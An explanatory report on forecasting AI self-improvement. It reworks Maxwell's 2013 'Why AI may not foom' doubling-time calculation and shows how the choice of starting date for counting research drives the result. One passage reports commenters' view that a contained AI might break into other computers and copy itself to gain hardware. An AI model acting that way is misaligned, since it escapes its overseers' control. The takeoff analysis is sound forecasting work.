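# AI software progress as a function of cumulative research, and how the starting date changes the doubling time

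## Software progress, research effort and doubling time

AI software progress is the reduction over time in the computing power an AI system needs to reach a fixed level of performance. Forecasters often express its speed as a doubling time, which is the time software takes to become twice as efficient. One way to estimate the doubling time is to treat software quality as the accumulated result of all research so far, and to compare each year's research with that total. A year that adds 50% to all earlier research should improve software much more than a year that adds 1%. The total depends on the date from which research is counted.

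### The same performance from less computing

Developers train an AI model by running arithmetic operations that adjust the model's internal numbers. The number of these operations is the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute required to reach a given level of capabilities. This report also calls algorithmic efficiency the "software level", or A, which doubles when the required compute halves.

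One example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms made it 700 times faster to train a model that predicts text as accurately as GPT-2, so A rose 700-fold.

Developers can also use the gain to get a better model from the same amount of compute. A newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, compares GPT-3 with the much later gpt-oss-20b, which used the same amount of training compute but does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. The post derives an improvement of two to five times a year from that comparison.

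No single estimate of the speed of progress is very reliable. The post's best guess is that the required compute falls about tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The GPT-2 case gives a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, but it covers only the first stage of training and one modest target.

Software progress also includes better training data, which Epoch AI's post argues may account for most of the measured gain. Some innovations also save more compute in larger models. In one experiment described in the post, the transformer (the design behind current language models) beat an older design by a factor of 6.3 at 10¹⁵ operations and by a factor of 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶. Measured progress can therefore speed up without any new discovery, because companies are building bigger models. This is a problem for any model in which accumulated research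 alone drives A.

### Research per year and research so far

Research effort, I, is the amount of research done per year. Cumulative research, R, is the total effort since some starting date. Effort is a flow, like a salary, and cumulative research is a stock, like savings. The table shows both for an imaginary field, using invented figures and arbitrary units of effort.

| Year | Research effort in the year (I) | Cumulative research at year's end (R) | Stock in years of present effort (R/I) |
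|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 30 | 90 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 110 | 5.5 |

In year 5 the field cuts its effort by a third, but the stock of research still rises because the remaining effort adds to it. The last column gives the stock in years of research at the current level of effort. At the year 5 level, the field would need five and a half years to repeat all the research it has done.

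Measuring the flow for real AI research is harder than it appears from the table, because researchers are only one of the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI systems that do research into a single measure of effort. They weight the growth of each input by its share of spending, but they found no data on the share for AI systems.

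### Growth rate and doubling time

The growth rate of a quantity X is its change per year divided by its size, or (1/X)(dX/dt). Adding ten units a year is a growth rate of 10% for a stock of 100 and 1% for a stock of 1,000. The letter g denotes the growth rate of research effort, but the formula for doubling time is the same for any quantity that grows at a constant rate.

With a constant growth rate g, a quantity that starts at X₀ reaches X₀e^(gt) after t years. It has doubled when e^(gt) = 2. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives gt = ln 2, so

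doubling time = ln 2 / g ≈ 0.693 / g.

People estimating doubling time in their heads usually use the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth per year. The exact constant for continuous growth is 69.3, but 72 is divisible by many small numbers and compensates for annual compounding at rates near 8%. The rule is less accurate at rates further from 8%. For continuous growth of 1.25% a year, it gives 57.6 years, whereas ln 2/g gives 55.5.

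When growth is fast, the percentage gain over a year is no longer close to the continuous rate g, so it has to be converted. A quantity that grows by a fraction p over a year has g = ln(1 + p).

| Growth over one year | g | Doubling time, ln 2/g | Rule of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00995 | 69.7 years | 72 years |
| 8% | 0.077 | 9.0 years | 9 years |
| 25% | 0.223 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years |
| 155% (the GPT-2 case) | 0.936 | 8.9 months | 5.6 months |
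| 900% (tenfold) | 2.303 | 3.6 months | 1 month |

The rule of 72 is useless at the growth rates reported for AI software, so doubling times should be calculated with the exact formula. Epoch AI's interval of twofold to fiftyfold growth a year corresponds to doubling times from twelve months down to about two months.

### Linear, exponential and faster

A doubling time fully describes a process only if it stays the same from one doubling to the next. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky shows when this happens, using a bond that pays $10 a year in interest. If the owner spends the interest, the total received grows linearly, from $10 after one year to $20 after two and $30 after three. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, those bonds earn interest too, and the holding grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

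*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, treats both cases as versions of one equation. The yearly improvement in software is dA/dt = kA^m, where A is the level of software, k is a constant and m measures how strongly the present level feeds back into further improvement. When m = 0, there is no feedback and growth is linear. When m = 1, growth is exponential. Values between 0 and 1 give growth that is faster than linear but slower than exponential. When m is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, which means A would reach infinity at a finite date.

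The paper also identifies a kind of growth, given by dA/dt = A ln A, that eventually becomes faster than any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. The illustrative figures below show the difference in doubling times, scaled so that the first doubling always takes one year. The A ln A row starts from a level of 2.

| Equation | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | All later doublings included |
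|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dA/dt = k (linear) | 1 year | 2 | 4 | 8 | no limit |
| dA/dt = kA (exponential) | 1 year | 1 | 1 | 1 | no limit |
| dA/dt = kA ln A | 1 year | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.32 | no limit |
| dA/dt = kA² (hyperbolic) | 1 year | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 years |

In the last row, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. In the row above, the doublings also get shorter, but so slowly that their total time grows without limit.

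*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* questions whether anyone in the field expects growth to become literally infinite. Growth would presumably hit some ceiling first, though a hyperbola could still describe it well over many orders of magnitude before then. Diminishing returns work against such growth. Economists usually represent them with the Jones law of motion, in which improvements may become harder to find as software gets better.

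### Days or decades

Interest in this number comes from an argument that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965. He argued that a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, says the argument depends on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He notes that this might fail. If a 10% increase led to only a 5% increase in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, there would be no explosion, because the total gain would level off at about 21%.

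Critics doubt the thesis. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad notes that the number of transistors on the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but computers did not become 33 million times more intelligent. This is evidence about hardware, though, and does not settle what the returns to better software are.

Even if the thesis is true, it does not determine how long a generation takes. Chalmers allows "within decades" for the step from human-level AI to something more intelligent. For the later step to superintelligence, he calls "within years" not unreasonable and notes that some people would say days.

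Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over the same range in a series of blog posts in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a single AI to pull far ahead of everything else, on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*). Hanson expected a broader change, in which many people's innovations build on one another, as they did in the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He still expected fast growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) credits him with predicting that the world economy would eventually double every month to every year.

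One of the two unknowns in this dispute is whether successive doublings get shorter. In a rough calibration, Cunningham and colleagues find that for AI progress to accelerate without extra outside inputs, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been around 9% since coding agents arrived and has been rising, but they say both the data and the model are very uncertain.

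The other unknown is how long the first doubling takes, which the shape of the curve does not determine. In the hyperbolic row of the table, the whole explosion lasts twice as long as its first doubling, so if that doubling takes a week, the explosion ends after two weeks. The 2013 essay *Why AI may not foom* gives a first doubling time of 58 years for an AI equal to the world's whole research community. At that rate, even hyperbolic growth would take more than a century.

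That essay got its figure by dividing a year of research by all the research before it. The year's research can in principle be measured, but the total also depends on when the count begins. In the imaginary field above, cumulative research at the end of year 5 is 110 units if the count begins with year 1, and 80 units if it begins with year 3. For real AI research, the count could begin with the first programs of the 1950s, with the rise of deep learning in the 2010s, or at some other point. Which date is right, and how much does the choice change the doubling time?

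## A worked example: from 80 research years to a 58-year doubling time

The figure of 58 years comes from John Maxwell, who posted *Why AI may not foom* on the forum LessWrong in March 2013. "Foom" is slang for AI takeoff. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines takeoff as an AI going from some threshold, often human-level ability, to being capable enough to control the fate of civilisation. A soft takeoff lasts years or decades. Maxwell moved from Yudkowsky's side towards Hanson's as he thought about their debate, and argued that there was a "decent chance" of a soft takeoff. He warned that he had no strong background in the subject.

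### Choosing an equation

Maxwell considered three models of a self-improving AI. One was Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, in which each splitting atom splits k others on average. The reaction dies out if k is just below 1 and grows without any further push if k is just above 1. Maxwell objected that the comparison gives no timescale for AI. Neutron activity in Enrico Fermi's pile doubled every two minutes because each generation of neutrons is so short, and there is no reason to expect software to improve at that pace.

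Another model had two quantities, the AI's cognitive ability c and its knowledge about cognition m, each growing in proportion to both:

dc/dt = pcm and dm/dt = qcm, where p and q are constants.

When Maxwell tried this with various parameters, growth exploded every time. This happens because c and m increase in a fixed ratio, so once both are large, each grows at a rate roughly proportional to its own square, which is hyperbolic growth.

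He preferred a simpler equation, which he drew from Chalmers's proportionality thesis:

du/dt = su.

This is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2/s. Maxwell said he favoured the equation, at least as a starting point, because it is obvious.

In the essay, u first means the number of upgrades to the AI's source code, then the quality of the software, and finally years of research. The calculation works only if all three rise in proportion. In the notation of the previous section, u is cumulative research R, and the software level A is proportional to R.

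### Putting in the numbers

The constant s decides whether doublings take minutes or decades. Maxwell split it into two factors, the hardware available to the AI, h, and the ease of finding further improvements. He wrote r for ease, but e will do here, since r already stands for returns to research. An AI on hardware that is twice as fast should find upgrades twice as quickly. Twice as much hardware should have the same effect if the AI can divide the search perfectly among its processors, which Maxwell considered a reasonable approximation. He then defined the AI's intelligence as u × h, so

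du/dt = e × h × u = e × intelligence.

The unknown here is e, and Maxwell got rid of it by looking at the moment of parity, when the AI is as good at AI research as all the world's AI researchers together. By definition, it then makes progress at their rate. That gives e = (du/dt)/(uh), and multiplying by h gives

s = (du/dt)/u.

The AI's doubling time at parity depends only on the research done per year and the research done so far. Because hardware cancels out, we can calculate the doubling time without knowing how large the AI's computer is or how to measure intelligence.

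Maxwell assumed parity in 2080, the median date that LessWrong users gave in 2011 for a "singularity". He pretended that AI research had begun in 2000, a date that one commenter called arbitrary. He counted a year of work by the whole research community as one unit, so cumulative research would reach u = 80 by 2080 and grow at du/dt = 1. The "effective rate of return" was therefore 1/80 a year, and R/I, the research stock divided by current annual effort, was 80 years.

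The method also works for a single project. Maxwell's example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Doug Lenat that could modify its own rules. At some point, EURISKO may have been improving itself about as fast as Lenat was improving it. If Lenat had put in five years of work by then (an invented figure), its doubling time would have been 5 × ln 2, or about three and a half years.

### Checking the arithmetic

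One eightieth is 1.25%, which Maxwell rounded to 1.3%. The exact doubling time is 80 × ln 2 = 55.5 years, while his figure of 58 matches the rule of 72 at 1.25%. Rounding the rate to 1.3% doesn't explain the difference, because it would lower the exact doubling time to 53.3 years. The error of about two and a half years doesn't affect his argument.

An AI with this doubling time is not much faster than the people it replaces. If human researchers continued at one research year per year, they would need 80 years to raise u from 80 to 160. The AI would need 55.5 years, because its improvements make it better at finding further improvements.

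| Years after parity | u with human research at a constant rate | u with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 1 | 81 | 81.006 |
| 10 | 90 | 90.7 |
| 20 | 100 | 102.7 |
| 40 | 120 | 131.9 |
| 55.5 | 135.5 | 160 |
| 80 | 160 | 217.5 |

After a year of self-improvement, the AI is about two days of research ahead of where people would have been. In this model, the AI's first doubling always takes ln 2, or about 69%, of the time that people working at a constant rate would need, whatever the size of the research stock. How long that doubling takes in years depends on the stock, which here is 80 research years.

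### What the calculation assumes

The 80 research years count as 80 units of software quality. This means the research of 2079 improved software by the same absolute amount as the research of 2001, so quality is linear in research. It also means human effort was constant from 2000 to 2080. Effort has in fact been growing, which changes the ratio of present to past research.

After parity, the AI's research speed rises in proportion to the quality of its software. An AI with software twice as good does twice as much research per year, with no delay for experiments or for training new versions.

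Maxwell's model also keeps hardware fixed after parity, because he thought careful planning could stop an AI that was not yet superintelligent from getting more. He agreed that extra hardware would matter a great deal. In his model, four times the hardware makes the AI four times as intelligent, and if that earned it four times as much money, it could buy still more hardware. Commenters doubted that the AI would stay contained, since it might break into other computers and copy itself onto them. Another commenter replied that an early AI might need expensive, specialised machines, so few other computers could run it.

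The equation omits human researchers from parity onward, which Maxwell did not discuss. At parity, they are still doing half of the world's AI research. If they kept working at the same rate alongside the AI, the equation would be du/dt = u/80 + 1, and the first doubling would take 80 × ln 1.5, or about 32 years.

The table shows how much these last two assumptions matter. The hardware figures are illustrative, but the 18-month doubling time comes from a commenter on the essay, who used it for Moore's law, the long-running trend in computing power.

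| Assumption after parity | First doubling of software |
|---|---|
| Fixed hardware, AI works alone | 55.5 years |
| Fixed hardware, human researchers continue | 32.4 years |
| Four times the hardware from the start | 13.9 years |
| Hardware doubles every 18 months | 7.1 years |

In the bottom row, the second doubling takes only a year and a half, because by then hardware has grown almost 27-fold and is still growing. The commenter was "fairly confident" that self-improvement on improving hardware would produce a hard takeoff within a few years. Maxwell's own equation gives nearly the same result, so the conclusion that takeoff would be soft depends heavily on holding hardware fixed.

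### The tiers test

A steady doubling time also requires the remaining improvements to follow the right pattern of difficulty. In Maxwell's test for this, each possible improvement multiplies performance by some factor and takes some intellectual labour. The AI makes the improvements in order, starting with those that offer the most gain for the least labour. Consecutive improvements are grouped into tiers, each of which doubles the quality of the software.

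An AI works twice as fast after finishing a tier. If the next tier takes twice as much labour, it takes the same time as the last one, and growth is exponential. Doublings get longer if the labour more than doubles from tier to tier, and shorter if it less than doubles. In the illustrative figures below, the first tier always takes 55 years.

| Labour in each tier, compared with the one before | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
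|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 55 years | 42 | 31 | 23 |
| 2 times | 55 years | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 3 times | 55 years | 83 | 125 | 187 |

If quality is linear in research, each doubling of quality takes twice as much research as the one before. Going from 40 to 80 units takes 40 research years, going from 80 to 160 takes 80, and going from 160 to 320 takes 160. The worked example assumes this linearity, so it is guaranteed to pass the tiers test exactly.

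We don't know what the real tiers look like. Maxwell compared this to asking whether an efficient algorithm exists for some task, which has a definite answer even if nobody knows it. A commenter thought this made prediction hopeless, and gave an example from mathematics. The proof that five colours are enough for any map takes half a page, while the proof for four takes hundreds of pages.

Chalmers called diminishing returns "perhaps the most serious structural obstacle" to his thesis, but he expected a 10% gain in ability to lead to more than a 10% gain in the next generation. He noted that Alan Turing was only modestly more able than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. Yudkowsky argued from evolution that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. Human brains are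 only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and they do not seem to need 1,000 times as many genes as chimpanzee brains, yet people can build far more impressive things than chimpanzees can.

Maxwell replied that evolution could change much more than software, including the number of neurons, their density, their connections and the supply of calories, and that gains in each may have multiplied the others. An AI confined to its existing hardware can improve only its software. This is a good reason not to infer the difficulty of software tiers from the history of the brain, though it does not show that the tiers are hard.

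He looked for more direct evidence in the history of computing. Between about 1970 and 2001, research on compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, made typical integer-heavy programs 3.3 times faster and programs heavy in floating-point arithmetic 8.1 times faster. Those gains correspond to doubling times of about 18 and 10 years. A commenter objected that this comparison holds the program fixed. If researchers can also choose a better algorithm for the same problem, the gain is more like a thousandfold, as it was for simulations of magnetised fluids. An AI improving itself could presumably change its algorithms as well as its compiler, so the larger figure is more relevant.

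Maxwell also worried about bottlenecks. If a programmer spends 5% of her time looking through code, a tool that makes this instant speeds her up by only about 5%. An AI made of many modules might likewise gain little from an upgrade to any one of them. Commenters answered that the economy is also complicated, yet it has doubled repeatedly because people find substitutes for whatever is limiting them, as when they replaced whale oil with mineral oil.

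### A ceiling on efficiency

One commenter rejected the idea that software efficiency can keep doubling. He argued that for any given task and hardware, some program is the best possible one, with an efficiency of 100%, so a program that is 25% efficient can double only twice. In practice the gains run out earlier, because most of them come from choosing the right general algorithm and data structures, and later tinkering yields less and less. Finding the best program is also uncomputable in general, meaning no procedure can do it for every problem.

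Another participant answered that the first human-level AI would almost by definition use new and suboptimal algorithms. The objector replied that an imperfect program need not have much room for improvement. The response was that people rarely find the best algorithm for a hard problem at the first attempt. Even sorting a list, a simple task with an exact solution, has around a hundred algorithms, and the best choice depends on the application and the hardware. Another reply was that a ceiling would be little comfort if the AI reached it only after becoming superintelligent.

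The objection is correct in principle, but how much it matters depends on how far away the ceiling is. Suppose growth slows smoothly as software approaches the best possible program, according to the logistic equation du/dt = ku(1 − u/K), where K is the ceiling and k is set so that growth at parity is still 1/80 a year. An AI that starts at 25% of the ceiling takes 66 years to double and never quite completes a second doubling. An AI that starts at 1% takes 55.7 years, almost the same as with no ceiling. The GPT-2 case had a 700-fold gain, so at least one working system started below 1% of its ceiling.

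### A growth rate that rises

Another commenter thought 58 years was far too long because an AI, unlike a person, can improve its own mind. He said that after one year at 1.25%, the AI would be better at improving itself, so it would grow by 2.5% the next year and 6% the year after, and would double its capability in five years.

A reply pointed out that if improvement is proportional to capability, the AI gains 1.25% of a larger number each year, so the growth rate stays at 1.25%. Maxwell's equation already includes the feedback the commenter wanted to add. The commenter accepted the correction and said he had meant that the growth rate itself would rise, because solving early problems would make later ones easier.

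That version is coherent, but it produces a doubling in five years only if the effect is very strong, with the growth rate multiplying by about 2.5 every year. If the growth rate instead rises in proportion to capability, it goes from 1.25% to only about 1.27% after a year, because capability has barely changed. The equation becomes du/dt = u²/(80u₀), where u₀ is the level at parity. The first doubling then takes 40 years, the next 20 and the next 10, and u would become infinite 80 years after parity. This is eventually a hard takeoff, but progress in the first decade would be unsurprising.

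The exchange ended with the observation that diminishing returns slow progress while early successes help with later ones, and that neither effect is clearly stronger. The tiers test reflects the same uncertainty.

### Intelligence as a single number

Several objections concern the product u × h. One commenter argued that performance rarely scales in proportion to hardware. In the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, doubling the hardware may let a computer handle 1,001 cities in the time it needed for 1,000. Maxwell answered that the faster machine would still solve the original problem in half the time. The commenter agreed but said this would not make it twice as smart, since a chicken's brain running 10,000 times faster would still not be superhumanly intelligent.

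This dispute doesn't affect the 55-year figure, because hardware cancels at parity. It does weaken the forecasts that involve added hardware, including the 14-year and 7-year rows above. It may also affect later doublings, if better software is more like extra speed than extra insight.

Others objected that the world's AI researchers are not a single entity with a single goal, and that an AI equal to them on average would be much stronger at some tasks and weaker at others. Maxwell accepted that one number was a coarse approximation, and said that by intelligence he simply meant the ability to do AI research. That definition makes du/dt = 1 at the moment of parity. But exponential growth also requires that an AI with twice the software quality do research exactly twice as fast, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

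### Do the units work?

The harshest critic called it "horrifically bad" to use schematic differential equations as if they meant something, and claimed that even naive dimensional analysis, which checks that both sides of an equation have the same units, would expose their flaws. Maxwell defended equations as a way of thinking that deserved no more weight than words. In the last reply, someone asked the critic to go on.

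The units in the central equation are consistent. If u is in research years, then du/dt is in research years per year, and dividing du/dt by u gives a rate per year, as s should be. The factor e must have awkward units, per year and per unit of hardware, but it cancels along with h. The critic has a better case against the step from research years to software quality, which needs a conversion factor that nobody has measured. This factor also cancels if quality is strictly proportional to research.

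The choice of unit doesn't affect the result either. In months, the stock at parity is 960 and the yearly addition is 12, so the ratio is still 1/80. Moving the start of the count does affect the result, because it changes the stock but not the yearly addition.

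## Why the zero point decides the result

One commenter on *Why AI may not foom* objected to using the year 2000 as the starting point, noting that the ancient Greeks discovered mathematics and logic that are distant precursors of what AI needs. The commenter wrote that if AI output is linear in research and the zero date is arbitrary, the rate of progress "depends entirely on choice of zero". This is correct for Maxwell's calculation once we know the year of parity.

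### How far the answer moves

Let T₀ be the zero point, the date from which we count research, and let P be the year of parity. Maxwell assumed a constant effort of one research year per year, so the stock at parity is P − T₀ research years and the yearly addition is 1. His doubling time is therefore

doubling time = ln 2 × (P − T₀) ≈ 0.693 × (P − T₀).

Moving T₀ back by one year adds 0.69 years, or about eight months, to the doubling time. In the table, parity stays in 2080 and only the zero point changes.

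| Zero point (T₀) | What happened then | Research years by 2080 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin | 68 | 47 years |
| 2000 | Nothing in particular (Maxwell's assumption) | 80 | 55 years |
| 1956 | A workshop at Dartmouth College launched AI as a field | 124 | 86 years |
| 1943 | Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of the neuron | 137 | 95 years |
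| 300 BC | Greek scholars were working on logic and geometry | 2,379 | about 1,650 years |

Any starting date from 1943 to 2012 is defensible, and the doubling time at one end of that range is twice that at the other. The bottom row is absurd as a forecast because the formula counts each year of Greek scholarship as equal to a year of work by the whole modern AI research community.

The parity year matters as much as the starting date, because the formula contains only the difference between them. Delaying parity by a year has the same effect as starting the count a year earlier. The parity years below are illustrations, and many readers today would choose a date earlier than 2080.

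| Zero point | Parity in 2032 | Parity in 2050 | Parity in 2080 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 26 years | 47 years |
| 2000 | 22 years | 35 years | 55 years |
| 1956 | 53 years | 65 years | 86 years |
| 1943 | 62 years | 74 years | 95 years |

Counting from 1956 instead of 2012 adds 39 years in every column, but the proportional effect is larger when parity comes early. The 1956 figure is 3.8 times the 2012 figure if parity comes in 2032, and 1.8 times if it comes in 2080. Someone who expects parity soon therefore has more reason to worry about the zero point than Maxwell did.

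### What "twice as much" requires

A four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre plank, and it is still twice as long in feet, because zero length is the same in every unit. Calendars start at different points, so the ratio of two dates has no useful meaning. The years 2000 and 1000 have a ratio of 2, but in the Hebrew calendar the same years are roughly 5760 and 4760, a ratio of only 1.2.

In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens called a scale like length a ratio scale and a scale like the calendar an interval scale, which are now the usual names. The zero point on an interval scale is "a matter of convention or convenience", according to a passage reproduced in the online reference Open Measure. We can replace every value x on such a scale with ax + b, where a changes the unit and b moves the zero, without losing any information. On a ratio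 scale we can change only the unit.

*Theory of measurement* illustrates the difference with mass and temperature. To measure mass, people have to agree on a unit, but to measure temperature in the ordinary way, they also have to agree on an origin. The Celsius and Fahrenheit scales have different origins, so the ratio between two temperatures depends on the scale. 20°C is twice 10°C in Celsius, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Ratios between temperature differences are the same on both scales. A rise from 10°C to 30°C is twice as large as a rise from 10°C to 20°C, whether the rises are measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

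Research per year has a true zero, which is a year when nobody does any research. The amount of research between two dates also has a true zero. Only the total up to now, which is the denominator of Maxwell's growth rate, depends on T₀.

The software level A doesn't have this problem, because a level of zero always means that no amount of compute would be enough. The problem appears when Maxwell uses years of research as a proxy for software quality. Saying that research began in 2000 then implies that AI software was worth nothing in 2000, and that the software of 2080 will be twice as good as the software of 2040. With a zero point of 1956, it would be only about 1.5 times as good.

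The rows of the table are therefore competing hypotheses about software, and at most one can be true. Physicists eventually found a true zero for temperature, at −273°C. If the relationship is a straight line, researchers might find a zero for cumulative research in a similar way by measuring software progress.

### The exponential exception

The commenter begins the objection by assuming that output is linear in research. The zero point matters for every kind of relationship except one.

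Suppose that software depends on cumulative research through some smooth, positive function, A = f(R). Research effort I is the rate at which R grows, so by the chain rule the growth rate of software is

(1/A)(dA/dt) = I × f′(R)/f(R).

Moving the zero point back adds a constant c to R, namely the research done between the new zero and the old one. Effort at parity stays the same. The doubling time is therefore unaffected only if

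f′(R + c)/f(R + c) = f′(R)/f(R)

for every c. This means that f′/f has the same value everywhere. If we call that value k, then f′ = kf, and the only functions that satisfy this equation are exponentials, f(R) = Be^(kR), where B is a constant.

If progress is exponential in cumulative research, moving the zero point does not change the doubling time. Shifting it by c turns Be^(kR) into Be^(kc) × e^(kR), which changes only the constant in front, and that constant cancels out of the growth rate. The doubling time is ln 2/(kI), which does not contain T₀.

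With every other function, the growth rate of software quality depends on the date when the count of research began. If quality is proportional to the square of R, the cumulative research since that date, its growth rate is 2I/R, where I is the current rate of research. If quality is proportional to the square root of R, the growth rate is I/(2R).

In an exponential relationship, each research year multiplies software quality by the same factor, whereas in Maxwell's model each research year adds the same amount. For example, if every research year improves software by 1.26% (k = 1/80), the doubling time at constant effort is 55 years whether the count begins in 2012 or in 300 BC.

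Measurement theorists have used this kind of argument more generally. Falmagne and Narens (1983) used a detailed example to show that if a scientific law must still hold after certain changes of scale, its possible forms are "extremely limited". They compared their project to R. Duncan Luce's 1959 paper on the possible laws of psychophysics, the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli.

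The proof doesn't show that software depends exponentially on research. A law can be correct even if it holds for only one choice of zero, as long as that choice isn't arbitrary. For example, the volume of a gas at constant pressure is proportional to its absolute temperature, but not to its temperature in Celsius. But anyone who uses a relationship other than an exponential has to justify a particular T₀.

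If software quality, A, grows exponentially with cumulative research, the zero point no longer matters, but Maxwell's conclusion still doesn't follow. After parity, the AI's research effort rises in proportion to A. If each unit of effort also multiplies A by a fixed factor, the yearly improvement in A is proportional to A². Growth is then hyperbolic, as in the rising-growth-rate version from the essay's comments, instead of the steady exponential growth that made takeoff look soft.

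### Looking for a true zero

The founding of the field in 1956 is the obvious candidate for T₀. Almost nobody worked on AI as such before then, so the date roughly marks the start of deliberate effort. The Greek objection still applies in a milder form, because the researchers at Dartmouth already had digital computers, formal logic and the 1943 model of the neuron. The commenter guessed that researchers might have started putting "AI" in their titles around 2000, and added that this has little to do with anything. The guess is about 45 years too late, since the proposal for the Dartmouth workshop already had "artificial intelligence" in its title. But the point about labels is fair, because researchers inherit the same earlier knowledge whatever their subject is called.

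Maxwell counted the entire field's work for the AI of 2080, but only Doug Lenat's own work in the EURISKO example. This much narrower zero point leaves out everything Lenat built on, including the programming language Lisp. If that earlier work took 100 years of labour (an invented figure, like Lenat's five years), including it would raise the doubling time from three and a half years to 73.

Another option is to start the count when researchers first developed the methods that current systems use. Researchers abandoned much of the AI work of earlier decades, such as large collections of hand-written rules, and it is hard to see why that work should count towards the quality of today's software. The count might then begin with AlexNet in 2012, although researchers had already trained the same type of network successfully in the 1980s. This zero point is also a problem for forecasts, because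 we can't know in advance when researchers will invent the methods that future systems use. If the AI of 2080 uses an approach invented in 2060, the count should begin in 2060, and the doubling time is 14 years.

The best match for a true zero is the first system that does the task at all. Before it exists, known software can't do the task with any amount of compute, so the software level for that task is zero. For Maxwell's purposes, the task is AI research, so T₀ would be the year of the first AI whose changes to AI code do more good than harm.

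This date could be very close to parity. The commenter also argued that doing a task well is often only slightly harder than doing it at all, and that the first program to manage a task, such as recognising images to a particular accuracy, often does it far faster than a person. Similarly, there may be only a small difference in quality between an AI whose changes to AI code nearly all make it worse and one whose changes are nearly all improvements. If so, the commenter argued, self-improvement could be very fast on human timescales.

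If parity arrived in 2080 and the first useful system in 2075, Maxwell's formula would give a doubling time of three and a half years. If the first useful system instead appeared in 2079, the doubling time would be about eight months. Both starting dates are illustrative, but they show that the formula that gave 55 years can also give a fast takeoff when only the choice of starting point changes.

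The short figures also have a weakness. The formula works only if quality rises from zero in a straight line, and a sudden jump from useless to useful doesn't fit that. We can infer little about later progress from the speed of the jump. The gap between doing a task and doing it well can also be long. Programs could play a full game of chess by the late 1950s, but none beat the world champion in a match until 1997. The commenter said that short gaps happen "often" but gave no measurements of how often.

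### A forecast with an adjustable start date

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) estimated the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Because the start date of AI research is uncertain, he varied it to see how much the probability changed. He deliberately ignored evidence about how close existing systems were to AGI, so his numbers are a starting point for a forecast and not a current estimate.

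Davidson treated each year of AI research as a trial that might produce AGI. He began with a probability of success for the first trial, then lowered it for every year in which AGI failed to appear. The "regime start-time" is the date from which he counted failures. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + n) in his preferred version. Multiplying out the chances of failure for the 16 years from 2021 to 2036 gives

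probability of AGI by 2036 = 16/(N + n + 15), where n = 2020 − T₀.

With N = 300 and a start in 1956, there are 64 failures and the answer is 16/379, or 4.2%. The table gives Davidson's results for five start dates.

| Start date | Davidson's reason for considering it | N = 50 | N = 100 | N = 300 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |
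| 1956 | The field of AI began | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 1945 | First digital computer | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1650 | Philosophers began trying to represent rational thought in symbols | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 5000 BC | People have always tried to automate their work | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |

A later start makes AI look faster in Davidson's calculation, as it does in Maxwell's, but the effect is usually much smaller. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 cuts Maxwell's doubling time by more than a third, but it raises Davidson's probability only from 4.2% to 4.8% when N is 300, his central value.

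The difference comes from N. Davidson's formula adds the years since T₀ (64) to N (300), which is much larger and does not depend on T₀. He chose N from other evidence, such as how long scientific fields have taken to reach ambitious goals and how long famous mathematical conjectures have remained unsolved. Maxwell's formula has no equivalent of N to reduce the effect of the start date. When Davidson tried a first-trial probability of one half, which he considered much too high, moving the start date from 1800 to 2000 raised the probability of AGI by 2036 from 7% to 43%.

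He also chose his start date for an easier question than Maxwell's. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that 1956 may be the first year in which people seriously tried to build AGI, so its absence before then tells us little. That is a good reason to ignore the Greeks when counting failures, but not when counting contributions, because Greek logic could feed into AI even though no Greek was trying to build one.

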